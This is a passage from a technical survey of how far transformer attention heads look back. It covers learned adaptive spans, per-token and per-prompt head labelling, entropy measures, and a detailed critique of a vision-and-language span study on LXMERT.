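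Chang, Subramanian and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End ASR with Adaptive Span Self-Attention*, applied the method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues to speech transformers. Each head learns the size and position of its window, which can extend by different amounts into the past and the future. The learned spans consistently improved on fixed ones across several speech recognition tasks. An earlier speech recogniser, described in *Windowed Attention Mechanisms for Speech Recognition*, learned windows notably smaller than those set by hand-written rules. Its designers had to stop the windows from shrinking to zero, so a very small learned window need not mean that the surrounding sound is useless.

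*On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (2020) measured attention in speech models without learned spans. For each frame, the researchers took the average distance of its attention weights, divided it by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1. They called the average over all frames "diagonality". A value of 1 means every frame attends only to itself. A frame can have a high value and still attend to other frames. For example, if the first of 401 frames has an average attention distance of 20, its value is 0.95.

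In a 12-layer encoder, the part of the model that processes the sound, diagonality generally rose with depth. The lowest layer used a wide range of context, while the top two layers had diagonality close to 1. However, layers 7 and 8 were more local than layers 9 and 10. To test whether the top layers needed attention, the researchers trained new models with feed-forward layers in their place. They used recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* and of telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection.

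| Attention layers | Feed-forward layers above them | Character errors, read speech | Word errors, Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| 11 | 1 | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 9 | 3 | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 4.0% | 9.2% |

Replacing the top two attention layers made almost no difference, but removing them without a replacement increased the errors. The top layers were therefore useful even though they hardly needed attention. This supports the earlier caution about the game agent that a layer whose attention has a tiny range can still matter to the result.

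### Comparing the layers

In the text models with learned spans, the upper layers attended further back than the lower ones, while in the 12-layer speech models attention was most local at the top. One possible reason is that the tasks differ. A speech encoder has to identify the sounds at each moment, and once its lower layers have gathered enough context, the upper ones can attend mainly to the current frame. A text model has to predict the next character, and a distant passage may help with that.

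However, the text figures are spans learned under a penalty, while the speech figures measure reach in models without one. Speech models also don't always attend more locally in their upper layers. In the speech model of Sperber and colleagues, the upper of the two attention layers had the wider ranges.

Text does not always produce the opposite pattern either. In *MoA*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose a window for each head in trained language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than the models in the early studies. They estimated how much the prediction error would change if each attention weight were zero, averaged the results over sample texts, and selected the windows that would add the least error within a fixed budget. Heads in the first few layers generally needed wide windows. In the last layers, most heads needed only narrow windows, but a few needed wide ones.

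This reverses the general trend in the text models of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, although both studies found a few upper heads with a long range. The difference may come from when each study restricted the span. A model trained under a span penalty can adjust its other weights to work with short spans, whereas a model trained without one can come to rely on distant tokens in its early layers, even if it could have learned to work without them. Model size and the use of characters instead of larger tokens may also contribute.

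The windows that Fu and colleagues selected depended heavily on the sample texts they used. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, with windows averaging a quarter of the input. With the same weights, the model retrieved the right information 25 percent of the time when they chose the windows using general text, and 95 percent of the time when they used news articles with summaries written by the original model. General text mostly rewards attention to nearby words, so it shows little about which heads are needed to find something far away.

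Heads in the same layer also differed widely. With one window size for the whole model, retrieval accuracy was 25 percent. It rose only to 31 percent when each layer had its own size, but to 95 percent when each head had its own. A single span therefore describes a layer poorly, since the average or maximum across its heads leaves out most of the useful variation.

Fu and colleagues averaged the attention of each head in these models over 256 inputs per task and found that a given head had a similar range on different tasks. This suggests that a trained head's typical range is fairly stable, although its range may still vary a good deal from one input to the next.

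Nakanishi's Multiscreen, a recent language model, still learns its windows, but other recent designs set them differently. *MSWA* (2025) divides the heads in each layer into four groups and gives them windows of a quarter, half, one and two times a base size. *ReWorld* (2026), a model that generates interactive scenes, changes which heads have a long window at every training step, drawing from 12 random sets. Every head therefore trains with both short and long windows, and none permanently specializes in long-range memory, so a head's window in such a design doesn't indicate any lasting property of the head.

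The best window also depends on what else the model contains. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) combines sliding-window attention with xLSTM, a recurrent component that keeps a running memory of the text. Larger windows made the model worse at using long contexts, because it could rely on attention and its recurrent memory received less training. Very small windows hurt its performance on short tasks. A model like this can therefore have a short window and still rely heavily on distant text through its recurrent memory.

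A head that uses distant text may respond little to what the text contains. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* that the heads whose attention patterns varied least between inputs put 19.0 percent of their weight on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 40.7 percent for other heads.

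## The vision-and-language study that read spans as sensitivity

Bhargava presented the proposal at a student workshop of a computational linguistics conference in July 2020. For the study, Bhargava added learned spans to a model that answers questions about photographs. The model takes in both words and pictures, so its spans can differ between the two kinds of input as well as between layers.

### The model and the task

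*LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) introduced the model, which has three stacks of transformer layers. Nine layers process the question, five process the image, and five cross-modality layers combine the two. In each cross-modality layer, the words and image regions first attend to each other, and then words attend to words and regions to regions. A separate object detector picks out 36 regions of the photograph and gives LXMERT a vector for each region's content, along with its coordinates, so LXMERT does not process pixels itself.

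Tan and Bansal pre-trained LXMERT on 9.18 million pairs of images and sentences. Bhargava fine-tuned their trained weights on VQA 2.0, a dataset with about 444,000 training questions on 83,000 images. The model had to choose each answer from 3,129 options. Bhargava tried three changes to the model: learned spans with a limit of 1,024, the learned sparsity number α, and LayerDrop, which reduces depth.

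### The results

Bhargava plotted the attention layers' spans during training. In the layers that handle only language or only images, the spans fell steadily, though at different rates. Spans for language in the cross-modality layers also fell. But the spans of the intermediate layers rose where attention covered both modalities, and spans for visual features in the cross-modality layers stayed high. Bhargava takes the need for a larger span as a sign of complexity, and concludes that the cross-modality layers perceive visual input as more complex than language.

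α also differed by modality. Heads that processed language mostly learned sparse attention in the intermediate layers, while α stayed below 1.5 for visual input. Some heads that began with sparse attention to images became denser during training, and attention was denser still where both modalities were present. Bhargava interprets this as a preference for vision over language, partly because of the perceived complexity of images.

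The table gives each version's accuracy on test-dev, one of the dataset's official test sets. The layer counts are for language, vision and cross-modality layers, in that order.

| Version | Layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original LXMERT (softmax) | 9-5-5 | 72.42% |
| Learned spans | 9-5-5 | 71.62% |
| Learned sparsity | 9-5-5 | 71.73% |
| Learned spans and sparsity together | 9-5-5 | 63.07% |
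| LayerDrop, one layer dropped per stack | 10-6-6 | 66.40% |
| LayerDrop, one layer dropped per stack | 9-5-5 | 66.51% |
| Larger model, labelled "default" | 10-6-6 | 66.35% |

Learned spans and learned sparsity each lowered the score by less than a point when used alone. Differences in training may have caused even that small loss. The original model's score matches the one Tan and Bansal reported, but Bhargava trained the new versions with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and did not tune the training settings.

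### LayerDrop and depth

Angela Fan, Edouard Grave and Armand Joulin introduced LayerDrop in 2019. It skips random layers during training so that the model learns to work without them, which lets the designer remove some layers later to reduce computation. Bhargava chose the layers to remove with a rule called Every Other, set to remove one layer from each stack instead of half. The 10-6-6 model then does as much computation as a 9-5-5 model, and the 9-5-5 model does about 17.5 percent less than it did with all its layers.

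Dropping layers by a fixed rule makes the model shallower, but its depth still doesn't depend on the input. "Is there a dog?" and "How many of the people behind the fence are wearing hats?" go through the same layers. Bhargava suggests that LayerDrop could count as adaptive depth if the network learned which layers to drop, but did not test this. Even a learned choice could show that some questions need more layers only if it varied by question. The GitHub repository *adaptively finetuning transformers* describes a design closer to this, in which a small additional network uses each image-text pair to determine which parts of LXMERT to fine-tune or drop.

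The LayerDrop scores are weak evidence of how much depth the task needs. Bhargava attributes the lower accuracy to strong regularization, meaning that randomly skipping layers constrains the model too much. Yet the larger "default" model, which apparently did not use LayerDrop, did no better, and all three models scored about 6 points below the original. When Tan and Bansal trained LXMERT for the task without pre-training, its validation accuracy fell by 4.8 points. A problem with the training set-up could therefore account for much of the loss. Bhargava also notes that the smaller LayerDrop model beat the larger one, but the gap is only 0.11 points and the paper gives a single score for each.

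### Why the proposal is attractive

Spans take very little work to read. LXMERT has 34 attention operations, counting both directions of attention between words and images, and each has 12 heads, so there are at most 408 spans to look up. Measuring attention directly would require running the model on many questions and storing a table of weights for every head for each question.

The spans also come from the same training process as the model's answers, so they may reflect what the task requires. Bhargava compares spans within one model, so the word and image layers share a dataset, an optimizer and a span limit. Differences in these settings complicate comparisons between the text and game models described earlier, but they cannot explain why some spans in LXMERT rose while others fell.

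The sparsity results add some support. Bhargava trained α in a separate version of the model, and its values also suggested that heads attend more broadly when images are involved. Read charitably, the claim is that a layer's span shows how much of a modality the layer needs to take in on average. A static span could in principle show this, even though it is the same for every question.

### Spans longer than the input

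A span limits a head only if it is shorter than the input. Tan and Bansal keep 36 regions for every image, so no two are more than 35 places apart in the list. Their paper gives no maximum question length, but Bhargava later released a code library for these methods, and the example on its download page, PyPI's *Fluence*, limits questions to 20 tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists LXMERT's default maximum as 512 text tokens, which is still only half the span limit of 1,024.

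The next table applies the mask formula to the most distant item in each list, using the ramp of 32 from Bhargava's library.

| z | Mask on the furthest of 20 tokens | Mask on the furthest of 36 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 |

Above 35, the mask is 1 for every word and every region, so a longer span makes no difference. The span can affect the model only in the lowest 3 or 4 percent of the range Bhargava allowed. If a layer's spans were in the hundreds, the task would give them no gradient, and a change from 400 to 300 would not change how the layer handles questions or images.

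Such spans could still fall steadily during training. The paper mentions no span penalty. The library's example includes a penalty coefficient of 0.000005, but that doesn't show whether the published runs used a penalty. In the standard code for learned spans, which Hugging Face's *adaptive span* reproduces with small changes, the training program must add the penalty to the loss as a separate term.

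Weight decay, a common technique that pulls every trained number slightly towards zero, could have the same effect. The library's example for LAMB, one of the optimizers in the study, includes a small amount of it. LAMB also scales its steps to the size of the numbers it adjusts, so even a weak pull can shrink a span steadily when no gradient from the task opposes it. Longer spans would lose more positions per step, which might produce falling curves with different slopes. The curves for the language-only and image-only layers could therefore look as Bhargava describes even if the content of the questions and photographs had no effect on them.

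### Evidence that the mask had an effect

If the mask were inactive, with every factor equal to 1, adding learned spans to the sparse model should have changed almost nothing, but accuracy fell from 71.73 percent to 63.07 percent in the combined model. Bhargava argues that spans work better with dense attention and that sparse attention reduces the mask's effect, but a weaker mask would not by itself explain a loss of more than 8 points.

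The order of the two steps might explain the low score. Bhargava applied the sparse function first and the mask second. In the earlier example, sparsemax puts all of the weight on "Maria", so if a mask then excludes "Maria", the head has no weight left and its output is zero. Softmax would leave weights of 0.24 and 0.09 on the other two words, which the head would rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. A short span is therefore much more damaging after a sparse function than after softmax. If this is what happened, at least some heads had spans short enough to exclude part of the input. A failed training run could also have produced the low score, and the paper doesn't report a second run.

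The starting values leave both possibilities open. Bhargava drew them from a Kaiming normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. The standard code stores each span as a fraction of the limit and, after each update, restricts it to between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.3 would then mean a span of 307 positions, while a negative draw would soon become a span of zero. So the mask could, by chance, be inactive in some heads and exclude regions in others. The library's example instead starts every head at 0.002, or about 2 positions, so the mask would affect both words and regions from the first step.

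### Distance between regions

Even a short span is difficult to interpret when the input is a list of image regions. Words in a question have an order, so a span of 2 or 10 words has a clear meaning. For image regions, Tan and Bansal write that "the order of the object is not specified", because neither the image embedding nor the attention layers use a region's place in the list. A detector could list a dog third and the ball in its mouth thirtieth, putting them 27 places apart even though they touch in the photograph.

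Shuffling the list of regions does not change the output of a softmax attention head, because each region keeps the same score. A mask based on list position changes this, since a shuffle can move a region into or out of the span. A span over regions therefore does not measure distance in the photograph or anything else the original model used. LXMERT receives the coordinates of each region, but the mask formula does not use them. The image model of Parker, Kumar and Roussy avoided this problem because its mask covered a square around each position, so a wider span took in more of the picture.

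Attention between modalities raises a further difficulty, because a word in a question is not at any particular distance from a region of a photograph. The mask formula also comes from models whose heads attend only backwards, whereas LXMERT's heads can attend to the whole list of tokens or regions. In the standard code, the mask for a short input counts back from the end of the list and is the same for every attending token. If Bhargava used the code this way, a short span over regions would keep whichever regions the detector listed last, and a short span over a question would keep its final tokens, including any padding added to bring short questions up to the standard length.

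This would make the span closer to a count of the items a head may use than to a measure of how far it attends. A count could still be informative, because a head that uses most of the regions would benefit from a long span whatever their order. But that head would also need a larger z to cover 36 regions than to cover 20 tokens, so the longer span could simply reflect the longer list. One could test this by giving the model 20 regions instead of 36 and checking whether the visual spans shrink to match.

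### Complexity and training time

Bhargava's curves show how spans change from one training epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next. Every epoch uses the same questions and photographs, so increasingly complex inputs cannot explain a rising curve.

Part of the confusion may come from the word "adaptive", which Bhargava uses for methods that change their behaviour "during training/run time". A static span adapts only during training. Bhargava's introduction contrasts learned spans with ordinary attention, which gives a head the same span however complex the input is, but once training ends, a static learned span also stays the same for every input.

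Tan and Bansal reported that the original LXMERT answered 88.2 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 54.2 percent of questions about numbers. In a version with static spans, each head would use the same span for both types, even though the number questions were harder for the model. Researchers could train separate models on the two types and compare the spans, or use dynamic spans and compare them question by question, but Bhargava did neither.

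It is also unclear what "complexity" means when comparing words with regions. The object detector is itself a 101-layer network, and Tan and Bansal gave LXMERT more language layers than vision layers to balance the processing that images had already received. A region's vector already summarizes much visual analysis when it reaches LXMERT, whereas the first language layer starts from separate word pieces. The long visual spans also appear only in the cross-modality layers. Spans fell in the image-only layers, which handle the same 36 regions. If images were more complex in general, one might expect long spans in both.

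### The sparsity results

The difference in α is more reliable. The sparse function depends only on the scores, so the length of the mask and the order of the regions do not matter. The finding that language heads were sparser than visual ones is therefore meaningful for this model, although Bhargava plots only six of the 12 heads in each layer and shows a single run. Correia and colleagues found that the scale of the scores also affects sparsity, so a complete comparison would count how many words and regions received any weight.

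Bhargava's explanation for the difference is less certain. Dense attention to images could have another cause, such as overlap between regions. If several of the 36 regions show parts of the same dog, a head may spread its weight across all of them because they contain similar information. A question usually has fewer near-duplicate words, and a single word such as "colour" or "many" can determine what kind of answer it needs.

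A modality such as vision can also receive dense attention without being the main source of the answer. In results that Tan and Bansal list for GQA, another dataset of questions about images, the question was the more useful input. A system that received only the question answered 41.1 percent correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for one that received only the image. These were separate systems, not LXMERT with one input removed, so the results do not show which input LXMERT relied on.

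### Why some spans rose

The objections above explain the falling spans better than the rising ones. A penalty or weight decay shortens spans, and random starting values could make some layers start with longer spans than others, but none of these would normally make a positive span grow.

The spans in those layers may have grown because they started too short. Tan and Bansal pre-trained LXMERT without a mask, so its heads had already learned to use all of the words and regions. If Bhargava's mask then hid some of the regions, training would lengthen the spans until the heads could use those regions again. This might happen most in the layers that match a question to an image, because a head that locates "the red cup" may need to check every region. The image-only layers might need shorter spans, since the detector has already described each region separately. If so, the rising spans show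 that some layers need access to many regions. This explanation is close to what Bhargava proposed, but it concerns how many items a layer must search through, not how strongly the layer responds to any one of them.

This explanation works only for spans below about 35. With the standard mask, the task cannot raise a span from 200 to 300 when the input has 36 items. Bhargava mentions a "minor modification" to the masking function but doesn't describe it, and it could change this conclusion. For example, if the program took the 36 mask values from the far end of the 1,024-position mask, they would correspond to distances of 988 to 1,023. Heads would then need spans near the limit to attend to anything, so a rise in the hundreds could be a direct response to the task.

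No later study appears to have repeated the experiment or disputed Bhargava's interpretation. A repeat could start the spans at several values and shuffle the regions of each image. If the same layers settled at similar spans from every start, the task would be a more likely cause of those spans than chance. If their spans still rose with the regions shuffled, the heads would be benefiting from access to more regions, whatever their position in the list.

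## How far heads look, measured input by input

A static span cannot show whether a head attends further back on one sentence than on another. To look for such changes, some researchers have trained heads whose span varies with the text, and others have measured where the heads of ordinary language models place their attention weight at each token.

### Spans that change with the text

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the dynamic span, which a head computes from the current token's vector, on text8 with a limit of 1,024 characters. The dynamic spans averaged 149 characters and the static ones 123, and both models had a validation error of 1.08 bits per character, so letting the spans vary with the input neither shortened them nor improved prediction. One possible reason is that a head can already shift its attention weights within a static span, so it gains little from varying the span as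 well.

The dynamic spans responded to the text. In the one example the paper plots, the average span rises at the beginning of words and in the middle of compound words, such as when the model must predict the "l" in "overlook". The next character is often hard to guess there. After "overloo" it is almost certainly "k", but after "over" the word could end or continue in dozens of ways, and earlier text may help narrow them down.

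The span may therefore track difficulty, but one example can't establish this, and the paper does not compare spans with the model's error on each character. A simpler rule could also produce part of the pattern. In the lowest layer, the span depends only on the current character, so a head that lengthened its span after every space would produce a rise at the start of every word, easy or hard to predict. It would not explain the rise inside "overlook", which probably comes from higher layers, where the vector for "r" can include information about the letters before it.

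The plot also averages the span over all layers and heads, so the rise could come from every head or only a few. Bhargava's proposal is about particular layers, and the average doesn't show how the span changes in each one.

### Labelling heads token by token

Donhauser and colleagues measured how far heads look in models without learned spans, mainly Llama 3-8B. They count a head as local for a token if at least 60 percent of its attention weight falls on a 128-token window of recent and initial tokens, and as long-context otherwise.

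Some heads were local on more than 95 percent of tokens, and others were local on fewer than half. The remaining heads switched between local and long-context attention depending on the token.

The researchers then tested how many heads could work with the local window alone. In one version, they ranked the heads by how often each was local and restricted the top-ranked ones to the window on every token. In the other, they restricted a head only on the tokens where it counted as local. Without lowering the model's scores, they could restrict up to about 60 percent of heads in the first version and up to about 90 percent in the second.

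The gap varied by task. For Llama on RULER, a set of synthetic tests with long inputs, the share rose from about 70 to about 90 percent. On LongBench, which includes summarization and questions about real documents, it rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. The researchers also hid a few useful examples in a programming prompt of about 11,000 tokens, most of it irrelevant. There, per-token labels could restrict more than 95 percent of heads, but performance with fixed labels fell significantly once they restricted more than 80 percent.

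The best fixed labels came from the test prompts themselves, so an unlucky choice of sample texts cannot explain the gap. However, the researchers ranked heads by attention weight rather than by effect on the answer, so a better fixed ranking might narrow the gap.

Another test kept the document in a question-answering prompt but replaced the question with a request to describe language models in a few sentences, which the model could do without the document. Significantly more heads became local, and almost all heads outside the first layer stayed within the local window almost all of the time. This is strong evidence that reach responds to the input, because the distant text was identical in both cases.

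### What one number per head leaves out

The gap between 60 and 90 percent roughly indicates how often a head's reach differs from its label. In a model with 100 heads, fixed labels would restrict 60 to local text and leave 40 with the full range on every token. With labels chosen for each token, only 10 heads would need the full range on average. If those 10 always came from the same 40, each of the 40 would need distant text on only about a quarter of tokens.

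A head that usually attends to nearby tokens but occasionally needs a distant one has a single learned span for both cases. A span long enough to reach the distant token overstates how far the head usually looks, while one that matches its usual reach cuts it off from text it sometimes needs. Training could produce either, depending on whether the rare benefit outweighs the span penalty, and the span alone does not show how often the head uses its full range.

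A fixed span could still reflect how often a head attends far back. Donhauser and colleagues ranked heads by how often they were local, and the rankings from different tasks were highly correlated, so some heads attend far back more often than others on many kinds of text. A single span for a whole layer would be less useful, because long-context heads appeared in every layer on the RULER tasks.

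The 90 percent figure shows how much distant attention the model could lose without getting worse at these tasks. It does not mean that heads gave no weight to distant text 90 percent of the time. At the 60 percent threshold, a head can count as local with up to 40 percent of its weight outside the window.

### Predicting reach from nearby tokens

Labelling a head exactly requires its scores for every token in the text, which removes most of the computational saving. Donhauser and colleagues therefore estimate the distant part. They compute exp(score) for each token in the local window and add up the results to get A. For the n tokens outside the window, they assume that the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The average of exp(score) is then exp(μ + σ² ÷ 2), so the estimated local share is

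A ÷ (A + n · exp(μ + σ² ÷ 2))

The method computes μ and σ² from the current query, the average key and the keys' covariance matrix. It can prepare the last two in advance, so checking a head takes no longer on a long text than on a short one.

Suppose 8,000 tokens lie outside the window and their scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The estimate for the distant part is 8,000 × exp(0.5), or about 13,200. If A is 22,000, the local share is 0.63 and the head counts as local. If A is 8,000, the share is 0.38 and the head counts as long-context.

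The estimate of the distant part is typically off by a factor of two to five. This is often accurate enough, because the local and distant totals typically differ by a factor of 15 to 50. The margin is smaller for the heads that attend far back most often.

A single distant token with a very high score can cause a larger error. Suppose one of the 8,000 tokens has a score of 12. Its exp(score) is about 163,000, and the true local share falls from 0.63 to 0.11. But one token barely changes the mean or variance of 8,000 scores, so the estimate stays at about 0.62 and the method wrongly labels the head local. A head that retrieves one name from thousands of tokens back could produce this pattern.

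Despite such errors, the shortcut usually matched or beat fixed labels. It was most reliable across tasks when the key statistics came from a different prompt made of random words. With those statistics, the prediction uses the current query, the nearby keys and the length of the text, but not the content of the distant text. The current token and its surroundings therefore often contain enough information to predict whether a head will attend far back. This is encouraging for dynamic spans, which must also be set before the head scores any distant tokens.

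### Fixed labels and labels chosen for each prompt

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, learn a fixed label for each head in a way that resembles a learned span. Each head gets a trained number, α (unrelated to the α that controls sparsity), which mixes two versions of its output:

output = α · (output with the full range) + (1 − α) · (output with only the first and most recent tokens)

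Each head's α starts at 1. Training adjusts only the α values, keeping the output close to the original model's while a penalty proportional to α pushes each value towards 0. After training, heads with α above a threshold get the full range on every input, and the others are restricted. The designer chooses what share of heads to restrict, which sets the threshold.

This method avoids a problem with learned spans, which get no signal from distant tokens if they start at zero. A head that starts at α = 1 has all of those tokens in range. Because ordinary text mostly rewards attention to nearby words, Xiao and colleagues trained the model to recall ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in long texts. In a search test, an older model with separate keys and values for each head was about as accurate with a quarter of its heads at full range as with all of them. A newer model needed half of its heads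 at full range. Its heads share keys and values in groups with one α per group, so a single long-range head can keep its whole group at full range.

*Elastic Attention* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network, called a router, to existing models to choose the labels anew for each prompt. In each layer, the router averages key vectors from the prompt, then gives each group of heads either the full range or a restricted one. The table compares this method with DuoAttention, which restricts 70 percent of heads throughout, on LongBench tasks using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

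| Task | Heads restricted by Elastic Attention | Elastic Attention score | DuoAttention score | Score with no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 64% | 49.9 | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| Questions on several documents | 63% | 48.9 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| Summaries | 73% | 30.1 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 74% | 68.0 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Synthetic tasks | 64% | 54.0 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
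| Code | 79% | 60.7 | 56.5 | 55.8 |

The two methods restrict almost the same share of heads on average, but Elastic Attention has the higher average score, 53.4 against 51.8. Changing the labels between prompts therefore seems to help, although the methods also differ in how they learn their labels.

The differences between tasks are weaker evidence about what the tasks require, because the router was trained to restrict more heads on some tasks than on others. Tang and colleagues set a loose training target of restricting all heads for code, summaries and learning from examples, but only 70 percent for questions about documents. The synthetic tasks are more informative because they were not among the training categories. With Llama, the router restricted about as many heads on them as on document questions.

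The targets did have an independent basis. In an earlier test, as the researchers restricted more of Llama's heads, its summaries barely got worse, but its question answering got sharply worse beyond a certain point. A model can often summarize a text from its general content, but answering a question may depend on one sentence.

In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the router gave some heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers, the full range on all six types of task. It always restricted others, and some heads' range depended on the task. Donhauser and colleagues found a similar pattern from attention weights, but the router chooses once per prompt, so its choices cannot show changes from token to token.

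### Entropy and the number of positions

Reach is not the only property of attention that can vary with the input. A head may also spread its weight over many tokens or concentrate it on a few. Entropy measures this spread:

entropy = −(sum of weight × ln(weight) over all tokens in range)

A head's entropy is 0 when it puts all its weight on one token and about 4.6 when it spreads its weight evenly over 100. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, call a head rigid if its entropy stays at or below 0.00001 in every segment of the input, and dynamic otherwise. To stay below that threshold, a head must put all but about a millionth of its weight on one token.

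In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another. Xu and colleagues conclude that labels prepared in advance cannot fully describe the heads, which agrees with the evidence on reach. They do not report how often heads switch. A single segment above the threshold is enough for a head to be labelled dynamic, so a head could change category while behaving almost identically on the rest of the text. To save computation, they calculate entropy from a rough summary of each block of tokens, and the result may differ from the entropy of the head's actual weights.

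Another way to measure spread is to count the fewest positions that together hold 95 percent of the attention weight. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this for Llama-3.3-70B on 1,000 reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes out while solving a problem. The count rose from about 32 positions with a context of 2,000 tokens to about 140 with 32,000. It roughly quadrupled as the context grew 16 times longer, in line with the square root of the length.

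This count gives the number of positions, not how far back they are. The 140 positions could be the latest 140 tokens, or they could be spread across all 32,000. If they were spread out, a head would need a very long span to include them all, even though it gave most of the text almost no weight. The result also concerns context length, so it does not show whether two texts of the same length would produce different counts.

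### Attention distance on reasoning traces

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, directly measured how far back attention heads look while Qwen3-4B-Base solved school mathematics problems. For each token in the model's answer, they multiplied each attention weight by its distance back and added up the results. They averaged these sums over the answer for each head, then sorted the heads into local and global groups, for example the 30 percent with the shortest average distances and the 30 percent with the longest.

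To follow the local heads from token to token, they used a second version that treats any distance above a cap as equal to the cap:

capped distance = sum of weight × min(distance, W)

In their training experiments, the cap W was 10 tokens. The capped distance usually peaked at the start of a phrase and fell as the phrase continued. For example, "by the" is enough to predict "way", but predicting the start of the phrase may depend on earlier text. The dynamic spans of Sukhbaatar and colleagues also rose at the start of words, although their model worked with characters and had a trained span.

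Li and colleagues also checked whether the peaks occurred where the model was uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token predictions. Across 70 problems, this entropy averaged 0.36 at the peaks, compared with 0.24 for randomly placed peaks. This is better evidence of a link between reach and difficulty than the "overlook" example, because it covers many problems and measures uncertainty separately from attention.

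The link may not be causal. Reach and uncertainty could both rise at the start of a phrase, because it is hard to predict and has fewer closely related words just before it. With a cap of 10, the measure cannot distinguish a token 11 positions back from one 1,000 back. A head could go from a valley to a peak without leaving the 128-token window that Donhauser and colleagues count as local.

Guo and colleagues looked for a related pattern in problems that require a model to track a changing state over many steps. Attention entropy rose as the reasoning continued, and higher entropy went with lower accuracy in all five models, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But accuracy also falls as the number of steps grows, and a longer text gives a head more tokens to spread its weight over, so length alone could explain part of the correlation.

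### Why the measures disagree

The measures in these studies can give very different results for the same head. The table applies them to three invented attention patterns.

| Where the weight falls | Average distance | Distance capped at 10 | Positions holding 95% | Share in the local window | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on the previous token, 1% on the first token, 5,000 back | 51 | 1.1 | 1 | 100% | 0.06 |
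| Evenly over the latest 101 tokens | 51 | 9.6 | 96 | 100% | 4.6 |
| All on one token 3,000 back | 3,000 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average distance, even though one head places almost all of its weight on the previous token. A small weight on a very distant token, such as an attention sink, can raise the average this much. The top and bottom rows have the same number of positions, but the weight falls 1 token back in the top row and 3,000 tokens back in the bottom row. The capped distance is nearly the same in the lower two rows, although only one of those heads attends far back.

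Comparing any of these measures with a learned span requires knowing what the span is supposed to represent. The share in the local window is probably the closest match, because it shows what a head would lose if a shorter span cut off the rest. But the result depends on the window size. A head that needs tokens 200 positions back would count as long-context with a 128-token window and as local with a 512-token one.

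### Whether the distant text mattered

Attention weights show how far a head looks on a given input, and comparing inputs shows whether that distance changes, but neither shows whether the distant text affected the answer. A head's output also depends on the values, and later layers may make little use of that output. Xiao and colleagues therefore define long-range heads by how much the model's output changes when they restrict those heads, and criticise earlier work that relied on attention scores alone.

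In the prompt with the unrelated question, the first layer still attended across the whole document, even though the answer did not depend on it. Judged by reach alone, the layer would seem to need distant text as much for that question as for one about the document.

Attention to distant tokens can even make answers worse. Qwen2-7B scored very low on RULER inputs of about 16,000 tokens with ordinary attention, but its score rose by more than 15 points when Donhauser and colleagues used per-token labels to restrict 85 percent of its heads on average. At least some of the weight those heads had placed on distant tokens was therefore harmful, which no one could have determined from the weights alone.

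## Interventions that test whether a head depends on its input

To test whether a model needs a head to respond to its input, researchers can replace the head's attention with its average over many texts, so that the head uses the same attention pattern on every input. If the model performs as well as before, it did not need the head to adjust its attention to the text. If performance falls, the size of the drop indicates how much the model relied on that adjustment.

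### Holding attention constant

In 2022, Hassid and colleagues ran this test on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, language models that process a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. The smaller version of each model has 144 heads and the larger has 384. For each of six English tasks, the researchers trained a small classifier on the frozen model's outputs, with either normal or constant attention.

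Holding every head constant lowered scores by an average of 8 percent relative to the original models. Holding half of the heads constant caused little or no loss in almost all cases, and some scores rose slightly. The table shows results for the smaller RoBERTa model, including a version in which each token attends only to itself. The tasks use different scoring measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

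| Task | Normal attention | Average attention | Each token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Detecting paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

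The effect of constant attention varied widely by task. It lowered the model's score by about a third on grammar and not at all on parts of speech. Heads can be useful even when their patterns never change. To find names, the model needed information from other words (it scored 0.89 with it and 0.55 without), but it could collect most of this information using the same pattern for every sentence. About 90 percent of the average patterns had a strong local component, in which each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours.

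The test could overstate or understate how much a head depends on its input. An average can poorly represent a head that switches between local and distant attention, so a better constant pattern might have reduced performance less. The classifier may also have learned to make up for some of the damage. Performance fell more when the models had to fill in missing words, the task they were originally trained on. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models are so specialized for that task, and they found a smaller drop in ELECTRA, a similar model with a different training task. But ELECTRA was much worse at filling in words to begin with, so its performance had less room to fall.

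The models that performed best with normal attention lost the most performance when it was replaced with constant attention. This suggests that better models make more use of input-dependent attention, although the trend is based on only six models from three families.

To choose which heads to hold constant first, Hassid and colleagues gave each head a trained mixing weight, g:

attention used = g · (attention on this input) + (1 − g) · (average attention)

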